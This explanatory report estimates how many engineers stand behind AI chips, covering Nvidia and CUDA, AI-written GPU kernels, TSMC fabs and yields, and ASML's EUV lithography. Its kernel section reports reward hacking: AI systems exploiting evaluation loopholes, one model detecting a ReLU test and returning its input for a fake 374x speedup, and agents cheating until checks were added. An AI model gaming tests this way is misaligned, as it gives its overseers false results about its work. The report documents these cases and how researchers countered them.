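People who train frontier models depend on engineers at other companies, who design the chips and write the software beneath PyTorch. The largest group works at Nvidia. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists about 42,000 employees at the end of January 2026, 31,000 of them in research and development. That is more than twice the combined staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. But many of these engineers work on video games, cars, robotics or networking equipment, so 31,000 is an upper limit on the number who work on Nvidia's AI chips.

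Nvidia's turnover was only 3.7% for the year, or about 1,550 people. Anthropic loses staff about three times as fast, judging by SignalFire's retention figure. If Nvidia's rate stayed the same and applied equally to everyone, 83% of its current staff would still be there in five years. Nvidia therefore probably has many experienced engineers who could take over a colleague's work or teach a newcomer.

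Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993, resigned as its chief executive in November 2026. On November 23, Nvidia announced that its board had reinstated him and that its finance chief, Colette Kress, had led the company while he was away. The board was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, and it heard from senior US officials before reinstating him. The US government evidently cares who runs Nvidia, but Huang's absence was too short to show how the company would do without him.

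### From architecture to tape-out

Engineers begin designing an accelerator by choosing its architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units and how much memory it will have, and how data will move between them. They check the plan by simulating how the chip would run the models they expect it to run. Logic designers then describe the circuits in a hardware description language, which is code that specifies what each circuit does in each clock cycle. Verification engineers simulate that description under as many conditions as they can to find bugs. This can take more people than the design itself, because the circuits can't be changed once the chip is made.

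Physical designers turn the description into a layout. Their software places billions of transistors and routes the wires between them, and the designers keep adjusting the result until every signal arrives on time and no part of the chip overheats. They then send the layout to the fab, a step known as tape-out. When the first samples come back some months later, engineers work to get them running. If they find a serious mistake, the company may have to change the layout and pay for another round of manufacturing.

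Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, supply most of the software for chip design. Together they employ tens of thousands of people, though many work on other products. Nvidia is both a customer and a strategic partner of Synopsys. A chip company could probably finish a design with the tools it already has, as long as its licenses stayed valid. It would need the toolmakers again when it moved to a new manufacturing process, because they have to adapt their software to each one.

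### OpenAI's first chip

Chip companies rarely disclose how many people worked on a design. The best recent evidence comes from Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom (OpenAI, 2026). The companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believe is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. Custom AI chips normally take several years, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*.

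TechPowerUp put OpenAI's chip team at about 20 people, led by Richard Ho and Thomas Norrie, who had both worked on Google's TPU. TBPN Digest (2025) put the team at about 40 engineers by September 2025. Both figures are second-hand but consistent with a growing team.

OpenAI's 40 engineers worked with two other companies to produce the chip. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica, a manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. Neither company has said how many people it assigned. If Broadcom had two to five engineers on the project for each one at OpenAI, which is a guess, the design took 120 to 240 people.

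The nine months also exclude the preparation. McKay's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* reports that by October 2025 the two companies had already worked together on chip designs for 18 months, so they must have begun around April 2024, about 26 months before they unveiled the chip. OpenAI says its own models sped up parts of the design but does not say by how much.

Jalapeño was probably easier to design than a leading Nvidia chip because it only has to run models, not train them. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says its most efficient number format may not be precise enough for training. OpenAI can also write the software for its own models, while Nvidia must support more than 7.5 million outside developers.

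Nvidia's hardware teams are much larger. Nvidia says more than half of its engineers work on software, which leaves fewer than 15,500 for hardware. These engineers design processors, network chips and whole servers as well as accelerators, so probably a few thousand at most work on a new accelerator.

Although Nvidia has many engineers of its own, in December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a chip startup, and hired some of Groq's employees. The price was $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much of that was for the employees, but the price suggests that a proven design and engineers who know it can be worth a great deal even to Nvidia.

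### The layers of CUDA

A chip is of little use to AI researchers until they can program it. They usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the model down into operations such as multiplying two matrices. For each operation, the chip runs a kernel, a small program written for that purpose. Several layers of software lie between the framework and the chip:

| Layer | What it does | Who maintains it |
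|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Lets researchers describe and train a model in a few lines of code | Open-source developers at many companies |
| Libraries, such as cuBLAS and cuDNN | Supply fast, ready-made kernels for common operations | Mostly Nvidia |
| Custom kernels | Perform operations that the libraries lack or handle slowly | AI companies and independent programmers, as well as Nvidia |
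| Compiler | Translates kernels into the chip's machine code | Mostly Nvidia, with some open alternatives |
| Driver | Reserves memory on the chip and sends it work | Nvidia, which has published part of the code |
| Firmware | Controls the chip from within | Nvidia alone |

Nvidia keeps its compiler, mathematics libraries and main driver library proprietary, and does not document the machine code (Stapleton 2026, *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack*). An outsider who wanted to take over maintenance would therefore first have to work out how the software communicates with the chip.

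Nvidia does not publish the number of people who maintain CUDA, but it can be estimated roughly from the company's headcount. Nvidia has at least 15,500 engineers who work on software, but many of them write code for games, cars and robots, train Nvidia's own AI models, or maintain some of its hundreds of specialized libraries. If 10% to 30% work on the layers that AI depends on, CUDA has about 1,550 to 4,650 maintainers. The percentages are assumptions, so the true number could lie outside that range.

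Maintaining the existing software for a year would take far fewer people. Suppose 20 to 60 are enough for each of five jobs: the driver and firmware, the compiler, the mathematics libraries, communication between chips, and testing and release. The minimum crew is then 100 to 300. Even with the lowest estimate of the number of maintainers and the highest estimate of the minimum crew, more than 1,250 people would have to refuse before maintenance suffered. A much smaller group could cause trouble if it included, for example, everyone who understood one part of the compiler, but Nvidia's turnover is so low that people who used to work on that part may well still be there in other jobs.

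Each new generation of chips takes more people because the compiler, the libraries and many kernels need new work. Nvidia launched its Blackwell chips in 2024 and expected to start shipping their successor, Rubin, between August 2026 and January 2027. If CUDA's maintainers stopped work, the chips already in data centers would keep running, and problems would appear first with the next generation.

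### Replacing CUDA

Leaving CUDA is expensive even for companies with good engineers. They have to rewrite core libraries, retrain staff and adapt their models, a cost that few are willing to bear, according to Tom's Hardware. Even so, several companies have built alternatives:

| Chips | Software | First announced | Use in training leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | JAX and the XLA compiler | 2016 | Google's Gemini, and some of Anthropic's Claude models |
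| Amazon Trainium | Neuron | 2020 | Some of Anthropic's Claude models |
| AMD Instinct | ROCm | 2016 | Little public evidence |
| Huawei Ascend | CANN | 2018 | Huawei's own Pangu models, which trail the frontier |

Reliable figures for the size of these teams are hard to find. Gemini and Claude are still good evidence that a company can train frontier models without CUDA if it has years to prepare. Google and Amazon could also tailor their software to a few large users, including themselves. AMD sells to many customers who already have CUDA code, so ROCm has to work with much more software that other people wrote.

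Cutting off customers can speed up the development of alternatives. In its annual report, Nvidia says export controls have effectively shut it out of China's data center market and helped its competitors attract developers and customers. The Chinese government has also encouraged companies to buy domestic chips. The same could happen if Nvidia's engineers withheld their work, because customers would have a much stronger reason to switch.

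AI may be reducing the work needed to replace CUDA. Stapleton directed AI coding agents to replace the CUDA software on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with an Nvidia chip. The driver took only about 900 lines of code. To decode the machine code, the project fed small test programs to Nvidia's compiler, used an open-source compiler as a second reference, and tested candidate explanations against the chip's results until every bit matched. The first kernel ran on September 26, 2026. Twenty-five days later, the computer was running a 35-billion-parameter model with no CUDA libraries loaded.

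This is impressive for one engineer, but unlike a desktop computer, a training cluster also needs software to coordinate thousands of chips. The replacement still used the public part of Nvidia's driver, and it needed Nvidia's firmware because the chip accepts only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature. Nvidia's control over the firmware depends more on a cryptographic key than on anyone's skill. If the firmware team left, managers who still had the key could approve a replacement team's code, but even skilled outsiders could not.

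Compilers could also become easier to replace. They are expensive to build and maintain, so *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether language models could replace the part that optimizes code for a particular chip.

The number of people does not seem to be the main bottleneck for CUDA. Nvidia has many engineers, and rivals have recruited enough to build working alternatives. It is harder to replace the years of accumulated software and the few people who have already led the design of a successful accelerator, such as the two former TPU engineers OpenAI chose to lead its team.

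### AI-written kernels

Writing kernels is a natural job for AI because a computer can automatically measure their speed and check their output. But an AI system may learn to exploit flaws in these tests, a problem known as reward hacking.

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI introduced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system translated PyTorch operations into kernels, kept a record of the best ones and combined their features (Clark 2025, *Import AI 401*). Sakana AI advertised speedups of up to 10 to 100 times, but the abstract of *The AI CUDA Engineer* reports a median speedup of 1.52 times on 186 of 250 tasks.

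Users soon found that some of the kernels owed their reported speedups to loopholes in the evaluation. One user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana AI had reported a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. The company apologized, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its results, according to a statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. In a later comparison, *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports that the system produced correct kernels for 82% of one group of tasks, with an average speedup of 1.36 times on that group.

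Similar failures continued. In KernelBench, a common test with 250 tasks, models try to write faster versions of PyTorch code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* warns that some models skip writing a kernel and call existing operations instead. In January 2026, Wafer's *Case Study* described a kernel that appeared to be 104 times faster than PyTorch but was reading garbage data. The kernel passed the company's checks until engineers added one for results that changed from run to run.

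Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found an even simpler trick. The operation ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the standard test used only positive numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the test and returned its input unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with other numbers. They also let PyTorch use the chip's fast matrix hardware, as most programmers would. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. GPT-5.5 was the best of seven models, but none of them could test a kernel and then improve it.

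In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave an agent at Nvidia seven days to improve a kernel for attention, the operation that relates each word in a text to the others. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and explored more than 500 ideas without human help, producing 40 versions of the kernel. The best was up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own cuDNN kernel and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the leading open one. Specialists had spent months on each of those kernels, but the agent could read FlashAttention-4's code and so built on their work. In some settings, the differences in speed were too small to measure reliably.

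Brodsky and Kashmira (2026), in *Kernel Forge*, report larger gains with only 50 rounds of improvement per kernel, but against PyTorch's basic mode, which is easier to beat. The size of a speedup depends heavily on the comparison:

| Source | Speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.88 times on average | PyTorch with fast matrix hardware |
| Brodsky and Kashmira | 1.5 to 2.8 times on four kernels | PyTorch's basic mode |
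| Chen and colleagues | Up to 1.035 times | Nvidia's expert-written attention kernel |
| Amazon's CompoundingKernel | 4.4 times on average | PyTorch code that AI agents had already tuned |

The last row comes from Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, and it is the broadest result so far. They used SOL-ExecBench, an Nvidia benchmark of 235 tasks that scores a kernel by how close it comes to the limit of the hardware:

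score = (*B* − *L*) / ((*K* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

Here *B* is the baseline's time, *L* the shortest time the hardware allows and *K* the kernel's time. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 20, a kernel that takes 40 scores 80 / (20 + 80), or 0.8.

Amazon ran more than a thousand Claude Opus 5.5 agents at once. For each task, a controlling agent chose either an earlier kernel to improve or a new design, and gave other agents different ideas to try. Separate software checked the answers. On November 11, 2026, the system ranked first on all three public leaderboards it had entered, with average scores of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91. It produced correct kernels for all 235 tasks, though two were slower than the baseline.

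The comparison is less demanding than Nvidia's attention test because, according to *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), the agents that wrote the baselines could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages. Still, Amazon's result covers 235 kernels, which would take one specialist almost 20 years at a month each. The paper has 13 authors.

People built the early system, approved repairs to it, shifted agents between tasks and decided which kernels to submit. They did not choose the designs or write the final kernels, and they could not have read all of those kernels, since the median one is about 7,000 lines long. Qu and colleagues had to add new checks when their agents discovered ways to cheat. They also dropped a kernel that was 1.62 times as fast as the baseline because it failed on extreme inputs, and for a time accepted one that ran at half the baseline's speed. They found that progress depended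 more on how quickly they could get reliable measurements than on the number of agents.

Agents can also improve the software for chips that compete with Nvidia's. Together AI, a cloud company, uses agents to rewrite kernels for AMD's MI355X and claims up to 3.7 times as many tokens per chip, according to *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026). The figure comes from the company's own tests. An engineer must approve every change before customers' work runs on it.

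Kernel specialists are therefore probably the easiest people in this part of the industry to replace, as long as someone who understands the chip still designs the tests. But replacing them requires a strong AI model. Nvidia and Amazon both used Anthropic's Claude, so a chip company that relied on agents in this way would need fewer kernel specialists but depend more on the people who keep Claude running.

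## How many people does a leading-edge chip factory need, and what do they know?

TSMC, which owns most leading-edge chip factories, had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, according to its annual report. That is more than twice as many as Nvidia and seven to nine times as many as Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

| Job | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | 10% |
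| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | 10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 | 11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | 2% |
| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | 8% |

Professionals, most of whom are presumably engineers, make up almost half of TSMC's staff, and the company is adding them much faster than technicians. Just over half of employees have a master's degree or a doctorate, while one in ten has only a high school education.

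The average TSMC employee is 36 years old and has been there for 8.9 years. Turnover was 2.9% in 2025, even lower than Nvidia's. This is consistent with TSMC hiring over 9,200 people and growing by about 6,700, which means about 2,500 left. In this respect TSMC is much closer to Nvidia than to Anthropic.

When TSMC had about 83,000 employees, 87% worked in Taiwan and close to 90% were Taiwanese, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. If 87% still worked there at the end of 2025, that would be about 79,000 people, though the share may have fallen as TSMC expanded abroad. Taiwan's government therefore has legal authority over most of the people who make the world's most advanced chips.

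Many of these employees work on older chips. The industry names each generation of its manufacturing process after a length in nanometers (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, processes of 7nm and below brought in 74% of revenue. Their share of the staff is probably lower, because an advanced wafer sells for several times as much as an older one. Assuming it sells for four times as much, these processes account for 42% of the wafers. But an advanced wafer also takes more work, so their share of the staff is probably between 42% and 74%, or 38,000 to 67,000 people. Fewer work on 3nm and 2nm, the newest processes in volume production.

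### The staff of one fab

TSMC's largest sites in Taiwan each contain several fabs, so its new Arizona site is a better guide to how many people one fab needs. Zafar's *TSMC Can Create Up To 12,000 Jobs In US* reports that the head of TSMC's Arizona subsidiary expected at least 6,000 jobs there, or about 2,000 for each of the three fabs initially planned. *Reshoring Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a lower figure of hundreds of skilled workers per fab, and in some cases over a thousand. That figure may leave out less skilled workers and support staff.

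TSMC's output gives a rough check. The company shipped the equivalent of 15 million large wafers in 2025, or about 166 per employee. At that rate, a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month would account for about 1,450 employees, including its share of headquarters and research staff. One leading-edge fab therefore probably needs between 1,000 and 2,000 people.

*Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) reports that scientists and engineers make up 39% of the U.S. fabrication workforce. At TSMC, 49% of employees are professionals. At those shares, a fab with 2,000 employees would have 780 to 990 engineers. If 28% of its employees were technicians, as at TSMC, it would have about 550 technicians. If each round-the-clock post required five people, about 110 technicians would be on duty at any time.

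| Role | Main work |
|---|---|
| Process engineer | Develops and adjusts the recipe for one type of step, such as etching |
| Equipment engineer | Keeps one type of machine performing as the recipe requires |
| Integration engineer | Makes the steps work together and traces electrical faults to their causes |
| Yield engineer | Finds the defects that ruin chips and works with the others to remove them |
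| Technician | Installs, maintains, calibrates and repairs the machines |

### When a machine drifts

A fab builds a chip in layers. For a typical layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, print a pattern on it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and clean the wafer. Other machines add metal or insulation, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The wafer then goes back for the next layer. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (1996), Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery counted more than a hundred main steps, made up of hundreds of separate operations. Today's leading processes have considerably more.

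Automated systems carry the wafers between machines and run the recipes, so people mostly deal with what goes wrong. Suppose an etching machine starts to cut slightly too deep. A measuring tool checks sample wafers, and software plots the depths on a chart with upper and lower limits. This method, called statistical process control, lets engineers notice a trend before any wafer is bad enough to fail.

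When the etch depth crosses a limit, the software stops sending wafers to that machine. A technician on shift checks for a worn part or a leak. If the machine seems healthy, an equipment engineer compares its sensor readings with those of similar machines, and a process engineer may shorten the etching time to compensate. An integration engineer decides whether the wafers already etched are good enough to continue. A later step can sometimes correct the error. If the engineer decides wrongly, the mistake may not show up until the electrical tests at the end, weeks later.

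TSMC's *YED*, an advertisement for yield engineers in Arizona, lists preventing such episodes as one of the job's main duties. The engineers must also set a schedule for reducing defects and take responsibility for the results.

### How small losses add up

Appleyard and colleagues distinguish line yield, the share of wafers that survive the whole process, from die yield, the share of chips on those wafers that pass the final tests. Both depend on getting a very long series of operations right. If each operation succeeds independently with probability *p*, the share that survives *n* operations is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

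| Success at each operation | After 500 operations | After 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 8.2% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 60.6% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

A fab with a thousand operations that each worked 999 times out of 1,000 would lose almost two thirds of its output, even though that success rate would be excellent in most industries. Real failures are not independent, since one bad machine can spoil many wafers in the same way, but the table gives a fair idea of the precision required.

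AI accelerators are especially sensitive because they are large. In a standard simple model, defects fall on the wafer at random and any defect ruins the chip it lands on. The die yield is then

*Y* = *e*<sup>−*AD*</sup>

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* the number of defects per square centimeter. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a phone chip of one square centimeter has a yield of 90%, and an accelerator of eight has a yield of 45%. If the number of defects doubles, the phone chip's yield falls to 82% but the accelerator's to 20%. Designers soften this by including spare circuits, so that they can still sell a chip with a small fault.

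A fab spends almost the same on a wafer however many of its chips work, so each good chip costs more when fewer work. If yield falls by 20%, the cost of each good chip rises by 25% (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). A fab that lost its best yield engineers might keep running, but it would make fewer good chips, and each would cost more.

### What they know

A fab stores its recipes, machine settings and measurements in computers, so much of its knowledge does not depend on anyone's memory. But Appleyard and colleagues found that many steps relied on "art and know-how rather than science". Engineers did not fully understand why these steps worked and could not easily reproduce them on other machines or at other sites. One manager told them that every new module (a group of related steps) would have at least one major problem to solve.

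Here engineers rely on tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may recognize from the pattern of dead chips on a wafer which machine probably caused it. Another may know that a certain adjustment looks sensible but causes trouble twenty steps later. They could write down any one of these things, but may not think of it until the problem occurs. Science has advanced since 1996, and fabs now collect far more data, but their processes have also become much more complicated.

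Training times give some idea of how much workers have to learn. According to Karsten and Koslosky, companies told the US government in 2023 that engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of additional training. Colleges in Arizona offer technicians a ten-day introductory course, and Intel offers them a one-year apprenticeship. TSMC follows a rule of thumb that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from formal courses. Industry representatives at a workshop were more worried about finding people with advanced degrees than about a shortage of technicians.

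### Learning curves

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured how quickly chipmakers improve, using quarterly data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Production costs fell by about 20% each time a company's accumulated experience doubled. They report that as much as 90% of output may be faulty early in a chip's life, and less than 10% later on. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% would cut the cost of each working chip to about a ninth, as would ten doublings of experience.

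A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as it did when another company made one. This suggests that much of the knowledge stays inside the company. But the rest of the industry makes many more chips, so by this estimate a company with a tenth of world output would learn three times as much from all its rivals together as from its own production. The knowledge spread between countries as easily as within them. Little of it carried over to the next generation of memory chips, and the effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations.

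A newer study, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), is closer to TSMC's business. It used data from 2004 to 2019 on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Goldberg and colleagues estimated a similar learning rate of about 22%, and also found strong learning across borders. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they found that experience with one process helped a foundry with others. That would make long-serving staff more valuable, because what they learned on one process would still be useful on the next. However, Goldberg and colleagues had to infer costs from prices with an economic model, and they could not tell whether the knowledge crossed borders through customers, suppliers or recruited engineers.

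*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes a fab's improvement to deliberate work on yield, in which engineers run experiments, trace defects and change the recipe. They learn little from output alone. The paper also finds that a company loses some knowledge when it moves a new process away from where it was developed. According to Appleyard and colleagues, putting more engineers on this work speeds up learning on a new process but affects how quickly the fab's other processes improve. Fabs that began with many defects found it very hard to catch up. In a simulation based on eight processes for making memory chips, one early producer's poor yield added almost $14 to a chip that would otherwise have cost about $15.

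*Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage* (Hatch and Dyer, 2004) found that chipmakers with high staff turnover significantly underperformed their rivals. Careful selection and training improved learning, but hiring people with experience elsewhere in the industry significantly reduced it. A likely reason is that much of what an engineer knows applies only to the fab where they learned it. Poor performance may also be partly the cause, since a struggling fab may lose more people and then have to recruit experienced outsiders.

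### A thousand engineers in Arizona

TSMC's move to Arizona is a large test of whether this knowledge can be transferred to another country. TSMC couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and delayed full production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025, according to Fortune (2024). It had already sent American engineers to Taiwan for 18 months of training, as Wccftech reported. It also sent more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year assignments, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). That is at least half the number of jobs planned for one fab.

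In October 2024, the president of TSMC's US business said the Arizona fab's yield was 4% better than at comparable sites in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*). This was the company's own figure, from before the fab had reached full production, but later results are consistent with it. TrendForce reports that the first fab is now mass-producing 4nm chips and that the Arizona business has become profitable after four years of losses.

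So TSMC can reproduce a process far from home, at least when it sends many of the people who know it. The engineers had other advantages. TSMC's 4nm process had been in volume production since 2022, so engineers in Taiwan had already solved most of its problems. Appleyard and colleagues also found that new processes did better when the receiving fab had the same equipment as the fab that developed them. The yield in Arizona doesn't show that the same engineers could have developed a new process there.

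It is also too early to say how well the fab will do without the Taiwanese workers, whose three-year assignments are ending, though TSMC may extend some. TSMC plans to start 3nm production at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027. Wccftech reported that the company was sending Arizona employees to Taiwan to learn the 3nm and 2nm processes, so the Americans still depend on their Taiwanese colleagues for each new generation.

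A thousand engineers are only about 2% of TSMC's professionals. If the engineers at one fab refused to work, TSMC could probably replace many of them with people from another fab that runs the same process. If the engineers at all of its fabs in Taiwan refused, replacing them would be much harder, because TSMC would have few other places to find such people.

### What one person can take along

Rivals have often tried to get this knowledge by hiring individuals. According to Che's *US-China tech war*, Taiwanese engineers who trained at companies such as TSMC have been a major source of know-how for China's chipmakers. The best known is Liang Mong-song, a former research executive at TSMC who went to Samsung and later became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest foundry. Samsung and SMIC both began mass-producing more advanced chips while he worked there.

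It is hard to say how much of that was due to him. A senior engineer can tell a new employer which approaches failed, which problem to tackle first and whom else to hire, which could save years of experiments. But one person can't tune hundreds of steps on unfamiliar machines. Samsung and SMIC already had large engineering staffs who could turn his advice into a working process. SMIC also remains behind TSMC, partly because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Goldberg and colleagues found that no country outside the United States had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, which suggests that recruiting a few experts is rarely enough.

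A more recent case shows how seriously TSMC takes the loss of one executive. Lo Wei-jen, a senior vice president who had helped bring its 5nm, 3nm and 2nm processes into mass production, retired and then joined Intel as an executive vice president. TSMC sued him in November 2025, saying there was a high likelihood that he had leaked trade secrets, according to Bloomberg's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025). It also accused him of breaking a non-compete agreement by failing to disclose the move, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sues Ex-SVP Lo Over Undisclosed Intel Move* (2025).

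A non-compete agreement keeps a person's experience away from a rival, even if he takes no documents. The trade-secret claim concerns specific information that TSMC alleges Lo accessed before he retired, including material on 2nm and on A14, a later process still in development. Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations (TechNode, 2025). Zafar (2026) reports in *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* that the authorities had begun seizing Lo's shares and property by July 2026. None of this shows whether Lo improved Intel's manufacturing, and any improvement would probably take years to become visible.

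Taiwan also treats some of this knowledge as a matter of national security. In a separate case over secrets from TSMC's 2nm and 14nm processes, one former engineer received a final sentence of ten years in prison and another former employee six, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Engineers can still resign, but such penalties make it riskier to take what they know to a competitor and reduce the leverage a rival's offer would give them.

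### Memory and packaging

An accelerator also needs memory close to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Each employs tens of thousands of people, but many work on ordinary memory or other products. HBM engineers have to thin, align and bond the chips without cracking or overheating them, which takes different skills from making a processor.

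TSMC then joins the processor and the memory stacks in a process it calls CoWoS. The chips sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that carries data between them. TSMC develops this technology centrally, alongside its new manufacturing processes. The 90,557 figure includes its packaging staff.

Packaging has its own yield problems, which are costly because the parts are already finished. Suppose a package holds two processor chips and eight memory stacks, and TSMC attaches each correctly 99% of the time. Only about 90% of the packages would work (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90), and each failure could waste nine good parts along with the bad one. TSMC's engineers also have to keep relearning the work because the packages are getting bigger. In 2025 they qualified an interposer 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and the company planned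 to start volume production in 2026.

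## How many people stand behind extreme ultraviolet lithography?

Leading-edge fabs depend on EUV machines that only ASML makes. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the company had more than 44,000 employees (in full-time equivalents) in 2025, about half as many as TSMC. Only 48 of the 327 lithography machines it sold that year used EUV light. The others were older types that print coarser patterns, mostly with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML also buys about 80% of the parts and materials in its machines from suppliers, so many of the people behind EUV lithography work for other companies.

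### From a drop of tin to a pattern

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a mask onto the wafer. The size of the smallest feature it can print is

*CD* = *k*<sub>1</sub>*λ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and *k*<sub>1</sub> depends on the manufacturing process. The best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nm and have an *NA* of 1.35. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and most EUV machines have an *NA* of 0.33. If *k*<sub>1</sub> is 0.3, the smallest feature is about 43 nm with DUV and 12 nm with EUV. ASML's newest EUV machines have an *NA* of 0.55, which brings it down to about 7 nm. (Process names such as "2nm" are labels and don't match these sizes.)

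The machine makes its light from tin. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, where one laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). At that rate, a machine uses 4.3 billion droplets a day.

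Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A collector mirror gathers the light, and other mirrors direct it to the mask, which is also a mirror. A final set of mirrors shrinks the mask's pattern and projects it onto the wafer. Even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 2% is left after eleven reflections (0.7<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.02). If each mirror reflected 65%, less than 1% would reach the wafer, and the machine would need more than twice as much light to work at the same speed.

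The wafer lies on a stage that moves it under the light in step with the mask. ASML's current standard model prints 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds, and an error of a few nanometers in the stage's position can ruin a layer.

| Part | Job | Main workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet generator and plasma chamber | Produce the light | ASML's light-source unit in San Diego, formerly a separate company called Cymer |
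| Laser | Hits the droplets | Trumpf, a German maker of lasers and machine tools |
| Mirrors | Carry the light to the mask and the wafer | Zeiss SMT, the chip-equipment business of the German optics company Zeiss |
| Stages | Move the mask and the wafer | ASML and its suppliers |
| Whole machine | Brings the parts together | ASML, mainly in the Netherlands |

### Estimating the EUV workforce

ASML has more than 16,000 people in research and development and about 10,000 in customer support. That leaves about 18,000 in manufacturing, purchasing, sales and administration. The company does not divide these totals between EUV and its other products, but its sales give a rough indication. In 2025, EUV machines made up 15% of the lithography machines it sold and 47% of its revenue from new and used systems (€11.6 billion of €24.5 billion). EUV's share of the work is probably closer to 47% than to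 15%, because an EUV machine is much more complicated than a DUV machine.

The estimate assumes that EUV takes up 40% to 60% of research and development, where much of the effort goes into new machines, and 35% to 50% of other work at headquarters and in the factories. Its share of customer support is probably lower, at 25% to 45%, because thousands of older machines also need service.

The suppliers' share can be estimated from what ASML pays them. The systems it sold in 2025 cost €11.4 billion to make, and 47% of that is about €5.4 billion. Some of this pays for ASML's own workers and factories, so suppliers may receive 60%, or €3.2 billion. If their sales are €200,000 to €300,000 per employee, that is 11,000 to 16,000 people.

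| Workforce | Total | Estimated number working on EUV |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, research and development | 16,000 | 6,400–9,600 |
| ASML, customer support | 10,000 | 2,500–4,500 |
| ASML, everyone else | 18,000 | 6,300–9,000 |
| Direct suppliers | – | 11,000–16,000 |
| All of these | – | 26,000–39,000 |

The result could be too low, because it leaves out spare parts and the companies that supply ASML's suppliers. Even so, the workforce is small for a technology that all frontier AI depends on.

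Zeiss SMT probably has around 8,000 employees, but some of them make optics for DUV machines. Trumpf has fewer than 20,000, and most of them make machine tools and lasers for other industries, so perhaps one or two thousand work on EUV. The San Diego unit probably employs a similar number, though it also makes light sources for DUV machines, and its staff are already counted in ASML's total. These three figures are much rougher than ASML's own.

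### One source for the mirrors

ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, but only about 900 provided parts and modules for its products. Many of those parts have only one supplier. Zeiss SMT, for example, is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML tells investors that it would effectively be unable to carry on its business if Zeiss SMT ended the relationship or could not make optics for a long time.

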